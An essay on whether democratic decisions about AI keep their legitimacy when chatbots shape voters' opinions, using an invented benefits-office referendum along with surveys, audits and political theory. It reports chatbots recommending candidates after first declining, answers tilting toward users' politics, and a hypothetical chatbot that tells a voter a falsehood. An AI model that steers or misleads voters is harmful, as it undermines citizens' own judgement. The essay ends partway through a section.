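# Can democracies decide about AI when AI shapes what citizens think?

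## The question and the ways AI reaches political judgement

Governments face more and more decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) that experts cannot settle for them, because every option sacrifices something people value. In a democracy the public makes the final decision, at least in principle and through elected representatives. But many citizens now form their opinions with help from AI systems, chiefly chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Can a public influenced by AI still make decisions about it that the losing side has reason to accept? The dispute draws partly on democratic theory and partly on recent experiments and surveys.

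Suppose a town holds a referendum on its benefits office. The council wants to replace most of the caseworkers with AI agents, programs that can read an application, ask for missing papers and issue a decision on their own. Claims would take two days instead of six weeks, and the savings would keep the library open. But forty people would lose their jobs, and applicants with complicated cases would no longer have the person who used to sort them out. This is an AI trade-off, meaning a choice about developing or using AI in which every option gives up something people value.

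Ruth, a voter with no strong view, asks a chatbot what the proposal would mean. The answer starts with the waiting times and mentions the appeals procedure only in its last paragraph. She asks two more questions, then has the chatbot turn her notes into a comment for the council's consultation page. The draft is more fluent than anything she would have written, and a little more favourable to the agents than her notes. She posts it and votes yes a week later.

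Ruth is invented, but some voters already behave like her. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. It declined to tell him how to vote but offered to compare the candidates on criteria he chose. It could describe the sitting senator's record on immigration in some detail, but had much less on her opponent, who had published less.

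### Four routes of influence

Here, "AI influence" means any change in a citizen's political beliefs, preferences or wording that comes from using or encountering AI systems, whether or not anyone intended it. AI can influence Ruth in four ways.

The most familiar way is deliberate persuasion, in which somebody uses an AI system to change opinion. The firm that sells the agents could put a chatbot on its campaign page with instructions to win residents over, and so could the caseworkers' union. David Rand of Cornell University, whose team built such a chatbot before the 2024 US presidential election, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* that a conversation of about six minutes moved people three to four times as far as a standard political advertisement. He attributes this to how much information the models produce and how clearly they explain it. If he is right, much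 of this persuasion works by giving people reasons, so it is not manipulation, which works by bypassing or exploiting their judgement.

AI answers can shift opinion without any campaigner behind them. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), a reporter describes asking Claude about a campaign-finance measure on the California ballot. Claude summed it up as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought the measure was really about the influence of big money. Neither summary is a lie, but a voter who reads only one may vote differently from someone who reads the other.

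The answer may also depend on who asks. In the last days before the November 2026 midterms, Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races ask the same questions through their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models rated each answer's partisan slant on a seven-point scale without knowing which setting had produced it. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that with memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, a small shift. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that when the team repeated the exercise a week after the election, the shift was 0.08 and no longer statistically significant. The team calls both analyses preliminary. Still, the tilt came from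 what the answers emphasised rather than from their tone or the political leaning of their sources, and emphasis is hard for a reader to spot.

Help with writing changes what a citizen says, and perhaps later what she thinks. Ruth's comment will reach the council as evidence of what residents want, though a model added some of its enthusiasm. The effect can be benign. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, a 2024 review by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a language model suggested less hostile wording to Americans arguing about gun control. Participants accepted the suggestions about two thirds of the time, and when they did, the quality of the conversation and the respect between opponents improved. But people were also reading a good deal of text that their opponents had approved but not written.

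The last way AI reaches political judgement is through the selection of what people see, which happens before anyone reads an answer. A chatbot or an AI search summary draws on a few sources out of thousands. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that campaigns now write material specifically for chatbots to find and repeat, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. The developer also selects sources. In the Princeton audit, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice before the midterms cited Democracy Works, the official voting-information source that OpenAI had built into the product. A week after the election none did, and a user who asked both times would have had no particular reason to notice the change.

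The differences between these routes matter for any remedy. A law requiring campaigns to label their chatbots would change the vendor's campaign page but nothing else in Ruth's evening.

### Three places where a decision can fail

Legitimacy is the quality that gives those who lost a decision a reason to accept it. In Ruth's town, the forty caseworkers most need such a reason. Legitimacy is distinct from whether people feel that the vote was fair. The caseworkers could be content with a rigged ballot after a skilful publicity campaign, or furious about a scrupulous one. The distinction matters here because AI systems could help to produce the feeling of fairness as easily as they could help to produce a yes vote.

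Many theorists hold that legitimacy requires deliberation, which means weighing reasons with others before deciding, rather than only adding up existing preferences. Ruth weighed reasons with a machine and met none of her neighbours. How much that matters depends on what one takes democracy to be. Summerfield and colleagues note that some accounts centre on leaders competing for votes, others on pressure from organised interests, and others on the procedures of voting, bargaining and deliberation. Someone who sees politics as a contest will find one more source of influence unremarkable, but someone who thinks a decision draws its authority from citizens reasoning together will care a great deal about who or what did the reasoning.

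The citizen's judgement may fail first. Ruth may believe something false about the agents, never learn that applicants would lose a right of appeal, or hold a view she could not defend because she adopted it from a fluent paragraph.

How citizens' judgements add up is a separate matter. Suppose 20,000 people vote and, without chatbots, would keep the caseworkers by 10,200 to 9,800. Chatbot answers change 600 of those votes. If 300 move each way, the result stands. If all 600 move towards the agents, the agents win by 10,400 to 9,600. When a shared influence pushes many citizens the same way, their errors do not cancel out. This can happen without a serious lapse by anyone, since each of the 600 may have been nearly undecided and read a reasonable answer with a slight lean. Conversely, voters can reason badly in unrelated ways and still produce roughly the result they would have reached anyway,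 because their errors cancel out.

The third failure is a poor match between the decision and what people want. In the simple case, the ballot has two options and most residents would have preferred a third, such as agents for routine claims and caseworkers for the rest. In the harder case, the decision changes what people want, and so how they later judge it. Five years after a yes vote, residents may have forgotten what a caseworker did and be glad that claims take two days, whereas after a no vote they might be glad that they kept a human being behind the desk. The referendum would then be a self-ratifying choice, meaning one that changes people's preferences so that they later approve of whichever option they took. Their approval would therefore be weak evidence that the town chose well.

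### How many citizens ask chatbots about politics

Surveys measure whether people have used a chatbot for politics, whether they plan to, and whether they are open to the idea. Headlines tend not to distinguish between these measures.

For the United States, Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports a survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. A survey by the National Conference on Citizenship with researchers from the Carter Center produced a far higher figure. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai) describes an earlier poll, which asked 1,892 registered voters in May about their plans. In Britain, Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen surveyed 2,137 adults during 2026 (*How AI is shaping elections*), and Luxton, Frelin and colleagues polled Scots in the week before the May 2026 Scottish Parliament election (*From chatbots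 to the ballotbox*). *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) cites the Dutch figure, which concerns plans for the October 2025 parliamentary election.

| | Where | What people reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | United States | Using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% | Pew Research Center |
| Use | United States | Using AI for election-related information | 40% | CITP Blog |
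| Use | United Kingdom | Using chatbots to find political information | 20.3% | Yousefi and colleagues |
| Use | United Kingdom | Having used AI to help decide a vote | 4.5% | Yousefi and colleagues |
| Use | Scotland | Having used a chatbot to help decide a vote | 7% | Luxton and colleagues |
| Planned use | United States | Planning to seek political information from chatbots | 15% | caucusai |
| Planned use | Netherlands | Planning to use chatbot voting advice | 10% | Erikson |
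| Openness | United Kingdom | Open to using AI to help decide a future vote | 14.1% | Yousefi and colleagues |

A difference in survey questions helps explain the gap between 8% and 40% in the same country and campaign. Pew asked whether people were using chatbots to find election information. The higher figure, according to Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين*, counts anyone who had used AI for at least one election task, and was up from 28% two weeks earlier. Asking about particular tasks probably captures people who would not describe a quick check of a rumour as looking for election information. It may also lead some people to overstate their use.

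The surveys' figures are closer for the use of chatbots in choosing whom to vote for. Of Pew's 8%, two in five wanted suggestions for their vote, or about 3% of all adults. Together with the two British figures, that puts the share of people who had let a chatbot help with a vote somewhere between 3% and 7%. The British survey's figures may be high, since 93.1% of its respondents had used a chatbot at some point, while only about half of American adults use one. For each person in that survey who had asked a chatbot how to vote, about three said they might.

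Studies disagree on whether younger people use AI more for politics. In Scotland, 13% of 16-to-24-year-olds had used a chatbot to help with their vote, nearly twice the overall rate. Pew found election use among 11% of adults under 50 and 4% of older people. Yousefi and colleagues, however, found no significant difference by age in political use.

The numbers are higher among people who use chatbots regularly. In a Yale University study of about 2,500 Americans who used one at least weekly, reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. Because the study observed regular users in a research setting, this figure is weak evidence about the electorate. The study also shows that a chatbot that first refuses to recommend a candidate may still recommend one later in the conversation. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate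 in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The Princeton team, which sent fixed questions, had found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers before the election and 34 of 616 after it.

All these figures leave out people who never open a chatbot but do read the AI summary at the top of a search page. About 65% of Americans say they encounter such summaries at least sometimes, so selection probably reaches many more voters than advice does.

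### Who decides about AI now

A referendum like Ruth's is unusual. Companies make most decisions about AI first, including what to build, when to release it and how it should talk about politics. NPR reports that before the midterms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published policies on how their chatbots should handle elections, Microsoft and SpaceX (which runs the chatbot Grok) published none, and Meta's election policy did not mention its chatbot.

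Legislatures set limits, usually later. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, while California's governor vetoed a bill in September of that year that would have required independent audits of AI models. Regulators can move faster on narrower issues. Brazil's Superior Electoral Tribunal banned chatbot voting advice in March 2026, and the Dutch data protection authority warned voters against it after testing several chatbots. Voluntary accords cover some of what laws and regulators do not. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish how they would handle severe risks from their most capable models, but no court can enforce that promise.

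The public therefore acts on most AI trade-offs indirectly, by electing people who may or may not constrain the companies. Those companies also supply the chatbots that voters consult, and the company behind Ruth's chatbot might well sell the council its agents.

### The views in dispute

One view holds that AI influence weakens the public's authority to decide, because a verdict shaped partly by a few companies' products is no longer fully the public's own. Others reply that parties, newspapers and advertisers have always shaped opinion, and that competition, criticism and the next election can correct for chatbots' influence as they have for these earlier ones. Advocates of citizens' assemblies would refer AI trade-offs to a group drawn by lottery to mirror the population. The group would hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations, shielded from outside influence. Others are more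 hopeful about AI and would use it in the process itself, either as a mediator that drafts statements a divided group can accept or as a set of representatives, one for each person. Some reformers would leave voting as it is and give the public control over how AI systems respond to political questions. Some would delay any hard-to-reverse choice about AI until citizens can judge it with more confidence, particularly if the choice could itself lead citizens to approve of it later.

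## The case that AI influence weakens the public's authority to decide

Suppose that chatbot answers do move 600 votes in Ruth's town towards the agents, and so decide the referendum. A caseworker who is about to lose her job might say that the town never really chose this. Behind her complaint is an argument that several scholars have made in more general terms:

1. A vote has authority over the losing side because it expresses citizens' own judgement.
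2. AI systems increasingly form that judgement.
3. A judgement that an AI system has formed is, to that extent, not the citizen's own.
4. The vote therefore loses some of its authority.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step, because "formed by a machine" and "not one's own" mean different things. The step is easy to miss because the two phrases can sound equivalent.

### Whether a vote needs citizens' own judgement

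The first premise has a long history. Rousseau defined moral freedom as "obedience to the law one has prescribed to oneself" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*). The caseworker voted no, but she belongs to the public that prescribed the new arrangement, so she can regard it as partly her own law. She cannot if the public was only passing on somebody else's decision. Mark Coeckelbergh's *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (2022) gives the extreme case of a citizen whom an authoritarian regime has brainwashed. She has no control over her political beliefs, so her vote is not an exercise of political agency, even if officials count it honestly.

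On a rival account, a vote has authority because everyone has an equal say, however they reached their opinions, so the 600 residents' votes count the same as anyone else's. But if the firm selling the agents could dictate how those residents voted, it would in effect have 600 votes while the caseworker had one. An equal say therefore requires that nobody else controls how people vote, though others may influence them.

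The premise becomes harder to defend the more it requires of voters. *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* (John Wihbey, 2024), which otherwise supports the argument, quotes the political theorist Russell Hardin's verdict that the typical voter is "politically ignorant and often misguided". If authority depended on well-informed judgement, few elections would ever have had it. *The classical key to the AI revolution*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, argues that even an AI system that correctly identified citizens' judgements could not ensure that they had formed them in informed debate as free and equal people. That condition is equally demanding, and anyone who uses it to fault Ruth's evening with a chatbot must also fault most referendums held before chatbots existed.

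### How far AI systems form it

Wihbey's version of the second premise concerns where preferences come from. He calls thinking "organic" if machines have not substantially shaped it, and points out that two popular projects take organic preferences for granted: aligning AI with human values, and using AI to find out what a public wants and turn it into decisions. If AI has already shaped those values and wants, the first project aligns AI with itself, and the second produces hollow results.

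Ruth's town could easily fall into this loop. A chatbot helps her write her comment, the council has another AI system summarise all the comments, and councillors read the summary as evidence of what residents think about AI. Wihbey adds that models learn from what people wrote in the past, while democratic politics often depends on preferences nobody has expressed yet. Residents who have never dealt with an AI caseworker may have to argue about it for a while before they know what they would miss.

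Coeckelbergh is concerned about epistemic agency, his term for a person's control over how she forms and revises her beliefs. He published his paper about a week before ChatGPT's release, with social media feeds, search engines and faked videos in mind. In his account, people who can no longer tell real footage from fake come to distrust their own judgement and other people's, and then depend on whoever has the tools to tell the difference. Algorithms that select what people see may also hide views that would have changed their minds. He offers these as conceptual arguments that hold only to the extent that people really live in filter bubbles, and he cites research suggesting that many encounter opposing views online. *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) extends the argument to language models and adds further risks, including relativism, since someone who concludes that every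 group has its own truth has little reason to revise a belief.

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) focuses less on individual voters than on the conditions surrounding a vote. He studies ballots that citizens start by petition. He finds that these have worked as safety valves for public anger, but only where there was informed debate and where unions, charities and community groups were strong enough to stop one faction from capturing the process. Altman argues that AI lowers three hurdles that used to slow such ballots: drafting a law that would survive in court, collecting signatures, and persuading voters. He imagines a European country in 2029 where a model drafts an initiative for mass deportation, directs the volunteers who gather signatures, and fills online forums with posts from invented mothers and retired soldiers. The measure passes with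 58% of the vote, and the votes are counted according to the rules.

In that scenario, each voter sees a different message. A retiree hears that immigration threatens pensions, while a young environmentalist hears about overpopulation. They vote on the same text without having taken part in the same debate. Altman thinks even people who read an AI summary of the measure may believe they understand it when they know only a simplified version.

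His real cases only partly support this scenario. The two hasty votes he describes in most detail are a Hungarian government consultation on Ukraine's accession to the European Union and Qatar's constitutional referendum of November 2024, which passed with 90.6%. Governments organised both, and in his telling neither depended on AI. They show that a government can manufacture a mandate without AI by holding a vote that leaves no time for debate, but he is only predicting that AI will make such votes common.

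According to his publisher, Botvinick (2026), in *AI and Political Freedom*, locates much of AI's danger to democracy in institutions: mass unemployment that makes authoritarian appeals more attractive, security crises that invite governments to abuse emergency powers, and politicised surveillance. Botvinick works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so he has a professional stake in the subject, though the views his publisher describes are not flattering to the industry. If he is right, citizens could lose the power to act on their opinions even if AI had no influence on what those opinions were.

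LSE's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), which summarises research by Chris Anderson and Elena Pro of the London School of Economics, gives a more mixed picture. AI tools can make it easier to take part in politics while making people's judgement less independent. Ruth might never have written to the council without a chatbot, but the comment she sent did not quite match what she thought. The tools can also help people work out what they want while making it harder for them to act on it effectively. A neighbour might use a chatbot to think the proposal through and write a careful objection, which a platform's ranking software then shows to few people. Anderson and Pro call this tension the autonomy paradox. They expect the same system to have different effects depending on the task and on how people use it, so their view supports the second premise for some citizens and undermines it for others.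 They propose a framework and a research agenda but do not estimate how many citizens are in each group.

Surveys give the premise limited support so far, since few people have used a chatbot to help them decide how to vote. Many more see AI summaries on search pages, and Andrew Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, cites a Pew study in which people who saw such a summary opened far fewer links and often ended their search there. But relying on a summary for facts is different from letting a machine form one's political judgement, and most voters have loyalties that predate chatbots. Many experiments now test the separate question of how far conversations with chatbots move opinions. Chatbots may sway opinions on AI trade-offs more easily than on other subjects, though. Ruth had no view on AI caseworkers before she asked a chatbot, so she had less to weigh its answer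 against than she would have had on abortion or taxes.

### What makes an opinion a person's own

Wihbey's word "organic" suggests too simple a criterion, that an opinion is a person's own if machines did not substantially shape it. A cult can plant beliefs in its members without computers, and a resident who uses a chatbot to check the council's arithmetic, finds a mistake and changes his mind seems to have done his own thinking. Self-government also does not require isolation from other people, and everyone forms most of their opinions with help. Baumann (2008) describes how feminist philosophers, who value autonomy, reject the idea that it means self-sufficient independence.

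The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, which concerns whether a person can act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move her are independent and authentic. Ruth was free, since nobody stopped her from voting no. Coeckelbergh compares situations like hers to nudging, as when a supermarket puts certain foods near the till but leaves customers free to buy others. That doesn't settle whether her opinion was her own. Philosophers have proposed several tests for autonomy. They designed these mostly for desires, so the tests need some adapting to apply to an opinion about a ballot measure.

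One test of whether an opinion is a person's own is whether she would endorse it on reflection. The idea goes back to Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who held that a desire is truly a person's own when she identifies with it rather than merely having it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin later required only that a person be able to ask whether she identifies with a desire, not that she actually identify with it. The trouble with this test is that an influence deep enough to change what someone wants may also change what she approves of when she reflects.

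John Christman, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on autonomy, looks instead at how a person came to hold her opinion. Roughly, he asks whether she would accept that process if she could see all of it and think about it without the process itself distorting her thinking.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) deals with a narrower case, in which a person stops wanting something because she cannot have it, through a process she is unaware of. The fox in the fable does this when it decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. He distinguishes this process from deliberately learning to live with what is possible, which he does not regard as a loss of autonomy.

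Three of Ruth's neighbours also vote yes after consulting a chatbot. Omar had intended to vote no, but the chatbot told him accurately how much sooner applicants would get a decision, and he decided that speed mattered more to people waiting for money than having a caseworker did. Helen votes yes because the chatbot told her, falsely, that the council would find every caseworker another job. Pete asks which way he should vote, gets the answer yes, and does not read the reasons.

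| | Omar (accurate arguments) | Helen (a false claim) | Pete (deference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the voter endorse the opinion on reflection? | Yes | Yes, until she learns the truth | He endorses trusting the chatbot, but has little opinion of his own to examine |
| Would the voter accept how he or she came to hold it? | Yes, unless somebody with a hidden motive chose the arguments | No | It depends on what he would find out about the chatbot |
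| Has the voter stopped wanting something because it seemed out of reach? | No | No | Perhaps, if he has given up on judging such things himself |

Omar's case is a counterexample to the third premise. A chatbot changed his mind, and his new opinion is his own by all three tests. This was persuasion, not manipulation, because he weighed the reasons himself. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes that AI should improve how citizens reason and not influence what they conclude, but in Omar's case improving his reasoning also influenced his conclusion. A workable rule would have to depend on how an AI system changes minds, because a rule against changing them at all would prevent the system from telling people anything important.

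Accuracy is not always enough, however. The firm that sells the agents could have had its chatbot give Omar only the true statements that favoured them, and he might well object if he found out. Coeckelbergh describes another way true information can mislead, adapting a thought experiment about a woman called Claire, who grew up among white supremacists and later learns that no scientific evidence supports their beliefs. Search results then keep showing her that white people in her society tend to be more successful. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why they are, and seeing it makes her old belief harder to give up. Omar's preference could also fail Elster's test if he read that the council could not afford to keep the caseworkers and then decided that he had never found them much use. Living with the result of a vote can likewise lead people to adjust their preferences to fit it,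 which is the problem of the self-ratifying choice.

Helen's case exposes a weakness in the reflective test. She would sincerely defend her vote, so her opinion would fail only a version of the test that gave her the true facts. It also passes Elster's test, because she wants the same thing as before, a good outcome for the caseworkers. It fails the historical test, since hardly anyone would be content to have reached an opinion through a falsehood. Whether she was also manipulated depends on where the falsehood came from. If the firm instructed its chatbot to make the claim, it exploited her judgement by lying to her. If the model made a mistake, nobody manipulated her, but her opinion is no more her own than if the firm had lied.

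Pete's case is the difficult one because nobody has manipulated him, so rules against manipulation would not help. He defers, meaning that he adopts a conclusion on someone else's word without weighing the reasons for it. People sensibly defer to doctors all the time. But voters in the referendum must decide how much shorter waiting times are worth compared with forty jobs, and no expertise settles what Pete ought to care about. He could reasonably rely on a chatbot for the facts, but if he also lets it weigh the waiting times against the jobs, his vote reflects priorities that came from elsewhere. In an interview with Stanford's business school, Andrew Hall notes that AI's political answers sometimes reflect its own values, which may differ from the user's.

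Pete also cannot easily apply the historical test to himself, because he cannot see why the chatbot favoured yes. This is close to what LSE's summary of Anderson and Pro calls the deeper problem, losing the capacity to know whether a political opinion is one's own. He might pass Dworkin's weaker test, since he could still ask himself whether the opinion is his own, but people who rarely ask this may get worse at it.

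So the third premise is false as a general claim. It holds for Helen, and for Pete to the extent that the chatbot did his weighing for him. A defender of the argument could restate the premise more narrowly, but would then need to know how many of the 600 were like Omar.

### Whether deferring to a chatbot is new

Pete's grandfather may have voted for decades as his union recommended. Others followed a party or a newspaper, and few people thought this weakened the authority of elections. Following a party can be a reasonable way for a busy person to vote roughly as she would have after more study. Sorota fears that AI will make deference worse, but he agrees that it predates AI. He describes a "paradigm of deference" in which citizens state their preferences every few years and officials and experts decide almost everything in between. If the grandfather's vote counted as his own, it is not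 obvious why Pete's shouldn't count as his.

Defenders of the argument can reply that the grandfather knew who was advising him. The union's name was on the leaflet, and everyone understood that a union wants to save jobs, so he could discount its advice. Pete knows that he used a chatbot, but not which sources it drew on or what instructions its developer gave it. He may not think to discount its advice, because, as Sorota observes, algorithms are presented as neutral.

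The grandfather could also do something if the advice turned out to be bad. Union members can replace their leaders, and voters can throw out a party that misled them. Altman asks whom people can hold accountable when a decisive argument comes from an AI system. *Digital Domination* (2025) makes a related point about advertising and social media algorithms. It draws on the republican idea of liberty (a philosophical tradition unconnected with the US party), which holds that people are unfree when they live under unaccountable power. On this view, even power used kindly is a problem if the people subject to it have no say. ChatGPT's users had no say when it stopped citing Democracy Works within a week of the midterms, though the change may have been sensible.

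This reply is somewhat generous to the old sources. Newspaper owners have pursued private interests while pretending to be balanced, and companies have paid for campaigns that looked like the work of ordinary residents. Coeckelbergh himself says that sensational and one-sided reporting was undermining citizens' epistemic agency long before AI. Chatbots are also easier to check in one respect, because researchers can ask a chatbot the same question hundreds of times, which nobody could do with a canvasser.

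The more convincing difference is that Pete's answer was private. The caseworkers' union can read a newspaper editorial urging a yes vote and answer it the next day, but it cannot answer a paragraph that only Pete has seen. Altman's worry about the loss of a common debate therefore applies to ordinary chatbot use as well as to campaigns, although the problem is smaller if a chatbot gives most people similar answers.

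The reply also changes the argument, because the objection is now to influence that is hidden, unanswerable or beyond anyone's control, whether or not a machine is involved. A newspaper owner who secretly sold his editorials would weaken a vote's authority in the same way, while a chatbot with published instructions and sources would weaken it less. Reforms can address these problems. Altman proposes labels on AI-generated political content, independent audits, penalties for faking grassroots support, and a compulsory period of public debate after an initiative qualifies and before the vote. The debate would probably help Pete more than the labels would, because he might hear the other side, whereas he would defer to a clearly labelled chatbot as readily as to any other.

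Even where the argument succeeds, it shows only that a vote loses some of its authority. Altman thinks the losers in his 58% scenario could reasonably doubt whether they had seen a genuine expression of the public's will. But their doubt does not give anyone else a better claim to decide. If the caseworker persuades everyone that the referendum was tainted, the choice may go back to the council, which already wanted the agents.

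The loss also depends on what the 600 would have relied on without chatbots, which might have been the council's leaflet or nothing. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a hopeful scenario in which citizens use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, work that currently takes time and expertise. A resident who did this would have more control over her opinion than before, and her vote would better express her own judgement.

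*DeliberationBench* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate the influence of language models, distinguishes worries that the caseworker's complaint combines: that AI influence will favour one political side, that it will leave the public less informed, and that it will deceive people or bypass their reason. A chatbot could be politically balanced and informative and still leave Pete with an opinion he has never examined. The caseworker may not mind how Pete formed his opinion if she thinks votes matter because they tend to produce good decisions. But if she accepts Rousseau's reason for obeying the result, she has grounds to mind, even if the chatbot's advice was good.

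## The case that shaped opinion is normal and democracy can cope

Another resident might reply to the caseworker that something had shaped people's opinions in every past vote too. Without a chatbot, Ruth would have read the council's leaflet, talked to a sister-in-law who once waited nine weeks for a payment, and perhaps followed her party. If influence on 600 voters disqualifies the yes vote, influence on everyone else would have disqualified a no vote too. The same reasoning would disqualify every existing law, including any law against political chatbots. Because the objection applies to every possible decision, it can't help the town choose between yes and no.

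This argument does not excuse every kind of influence, since bribery and lying are also as old as politics. It shows only that AI influence does not taint a decision simply because it is influence. Anyone who accepts this still has to explain why the losing side should accept a result if the public never had a will free of outside influence. Three theorists offered answers before ChatGPT, with human persuaders in mind.

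### How politics produces the public's will

In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a 1942 book chapter, the economist Joseph Schumpeter attacked the belief that voters share a common good and elect people to carry it out. He argued that people disagree about ultimate values and that no amount of reasoning will settle those disagreements. Even a shared goal leaves most policy questions open, since people who all want health may still disagree about vaccination.

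Schumpeter thought that individual opinions, even if they add up to no common will, would deserve respect only if citizens knew what they wanted, judged the facts and drew their own conclusions, independently of pressure groups and propaganda. He argued that people come close to this in their work and family life, where they feel the results of their mistakes, but not on national questions. The typical citizen, he wrote, puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. Groups with something to gain can therefore shape the popular will and, within wide limits, even create it, and he called the result a "manufactured will". He concluded that the will of the people is mostly a product of politics and seldom drives it.

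Schumpeter did not think that influence makes every want artificial. Shoe manufacturers helped to create the desire for shoes, but the desire is genuine because people wear the shoes and find out which ones suit them. He added in a footnote that genuine wishes also come from past influences, including propaganda. So a want's origin matters less than whether people have been able to test it against experience. Schumpeter observed that advertising will not sell a bad cigarette for ever, but the public has no easy way to try out many of its most important political decisions.

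His solution was to ask less of voters. He defined democracy as a system in which would-be leaders win the right to make political decisions through "a competitive struggle for the people's vote". Voters choose a government and can later throw it out, while the government decides the issues. Under this definition, manufactured opinion is a normal part of democracy rather than a sign that it has broken down.

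This defence gives the caseworker a reason to accept that the council holds office, because she can help to remove it, but it offers little support for a referendum on a single issue. Even so, Schumpeter might have thought better of Ruth's referendum than of most national votes. He believed that people understand local affairs better than distant ones, and he suspected that the limits of manufactured opinion would show more clearly if voters decided more issues directly.

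The French political theorist Bernard Manin argued in a 1987 article that the source of legitimacy is "not the predetermined will of individuals" but deliberation, the process that forms it. He was criticizing a tradition that includes Rousseau, who wanted citizens to make up their minds without communicating with one another. Manin argued that people begin a political discussion with some wishes and some information, both incomplete and often in conflict. As they hear arguments, they discover consequences they had missed and sometimes change their goals. In his view, legitimacy therefore cannot rest on what people wanted before deliberating, because they had not yet formed a complete will.

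It follows that Ruth's lack of a view at the start of her evening was no defect, and that the losers need not find their own will in the result, though Rousseau's account requires them to. The caseworker has reason to accept a decision if everyone could take part in the discussion that led to it and the majority considered her side's arguments before rejecting them. But this condition is demanding, because Manin requires both conflicting arguments and an audience that hears them. A voter who reads one answer alone in her kitchen has had only part of that.

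In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, the political scientist Lisa Disch (2011) examined elected politicians and others who claim to speak for people. She started from what she calls the dilemma of democratic competence. Researchers expect governments to respond to what citizens prefer, but they find that those preferences depend on context, such as how somebody has framed an issue. If politicians supply the framing, a government that follows public opinion is partly responding to its own influence. Many scholars take this as evidence that voters are incompetent. Disch instead blames the expectation of responsiveness, which assumes that citizens "form and fix their preferences prior to engaging with political institutions" (quoted in Democracy Paradox, *Is Representation Democratic?*, 2022).

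Disch argues that representation helps create the interests it represents. Before the referendum, applicants with complicated cases were strangers who shared a waiting room. Once the caseworkers' union speaks for them at a council meeting, some may come to see themselves as a group with a common interest in keeping a person behind the desk. The union turns problems they already had into a political demand. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), she says that people want both control over their representatives and creativity from them, and that the two conflict. A representative under complete control could only repeat what voters already thought.

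If leaders help create the interests they serve, their followers' approval proves little. Disch therefore judges legitimacy by what she calls reflexivity, a property of the whole political system. Roughly, a system is reflexive if it prompts people to object to what others say on their behalf and makes those others respond. One difficulty is how far leaders can be said to create interests, because if representation created them entirely, nobody could misrepresent them. A critic who says the union served the applicants badly needs facts that don't depend on what anyone says, such as missed payments.

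### A standard of open competition and reversibility

These accounts differ a good deal, but together they suggest four conditions under which the losing side can accept a decision that rests on shaped opinion: citizens can hear from rival sources, people who object can organise and publish, elections are held regularly, and a later majority can undo an earlier one's decisions.

The last condition matters because rivals and critics need time to correct a mistaken public, and some decisions must be made before they can do so. Schumpeter accepted Lincoln's remark that nobody can fool all the people all the time, but replied that history is a series of short-run situations that "may alter the course of events for good".

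A market with a handful of AI providers arguably meets the standard. Ruth can put her question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in ten minutes, which is easier than buying three newspapers. Few companies can afford to build such systems, but on Schumpeter's view that is no objection. He thought that political competition was always imperfect, and that people were free to compete for leadership only in the sense that anyone is free to start another textile mill.

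However, AI companies compete for users, which is different from arguing over the answer to Ruth's question. A smoker notices a bad cigarette, but Pete, who voted yes because a chatbot told him to, will probably never learn that its advice was poor, so he has no reason to switch. Rival newspapers also tend to attack each other's claims, whereas one chatbot does not normally comment on what another has told Pete. And while a town with three newspapers might have one that supports the union, every large AI provider stands to gain if councils buy AI agents. That shared interest does not show that their chatbots favour the agents, but if they do, competition between the companies is an unreliable safeguard.

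But the chatbot market does not have to meet the standard alone. Newspaper owners are not elected either. The caseworkers need a political system in which the union can still reach voters, opponents can still answer the council, and the council still faces re-election. Most of that system is intact, since only a few per cent of citizens have let a chatbot help with a vote so far. Even a single provider might do little harm if people also read, argue and go to meetings, but if they consulted nothing else, having ten to choose from would not be enough.

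### What the sceptics claim and concede

Two recent papers argue that fears about AI and politics go beyond the evidence. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) looks back at the elections of 2023 and 2024. It defines democracy minimally, much as Schumpeter did, as a system in which rulers are chosen through competitive elections. But it finds voters hard to persuade, whereas Schumpeter thought organised groups could lead them almost anywhere.

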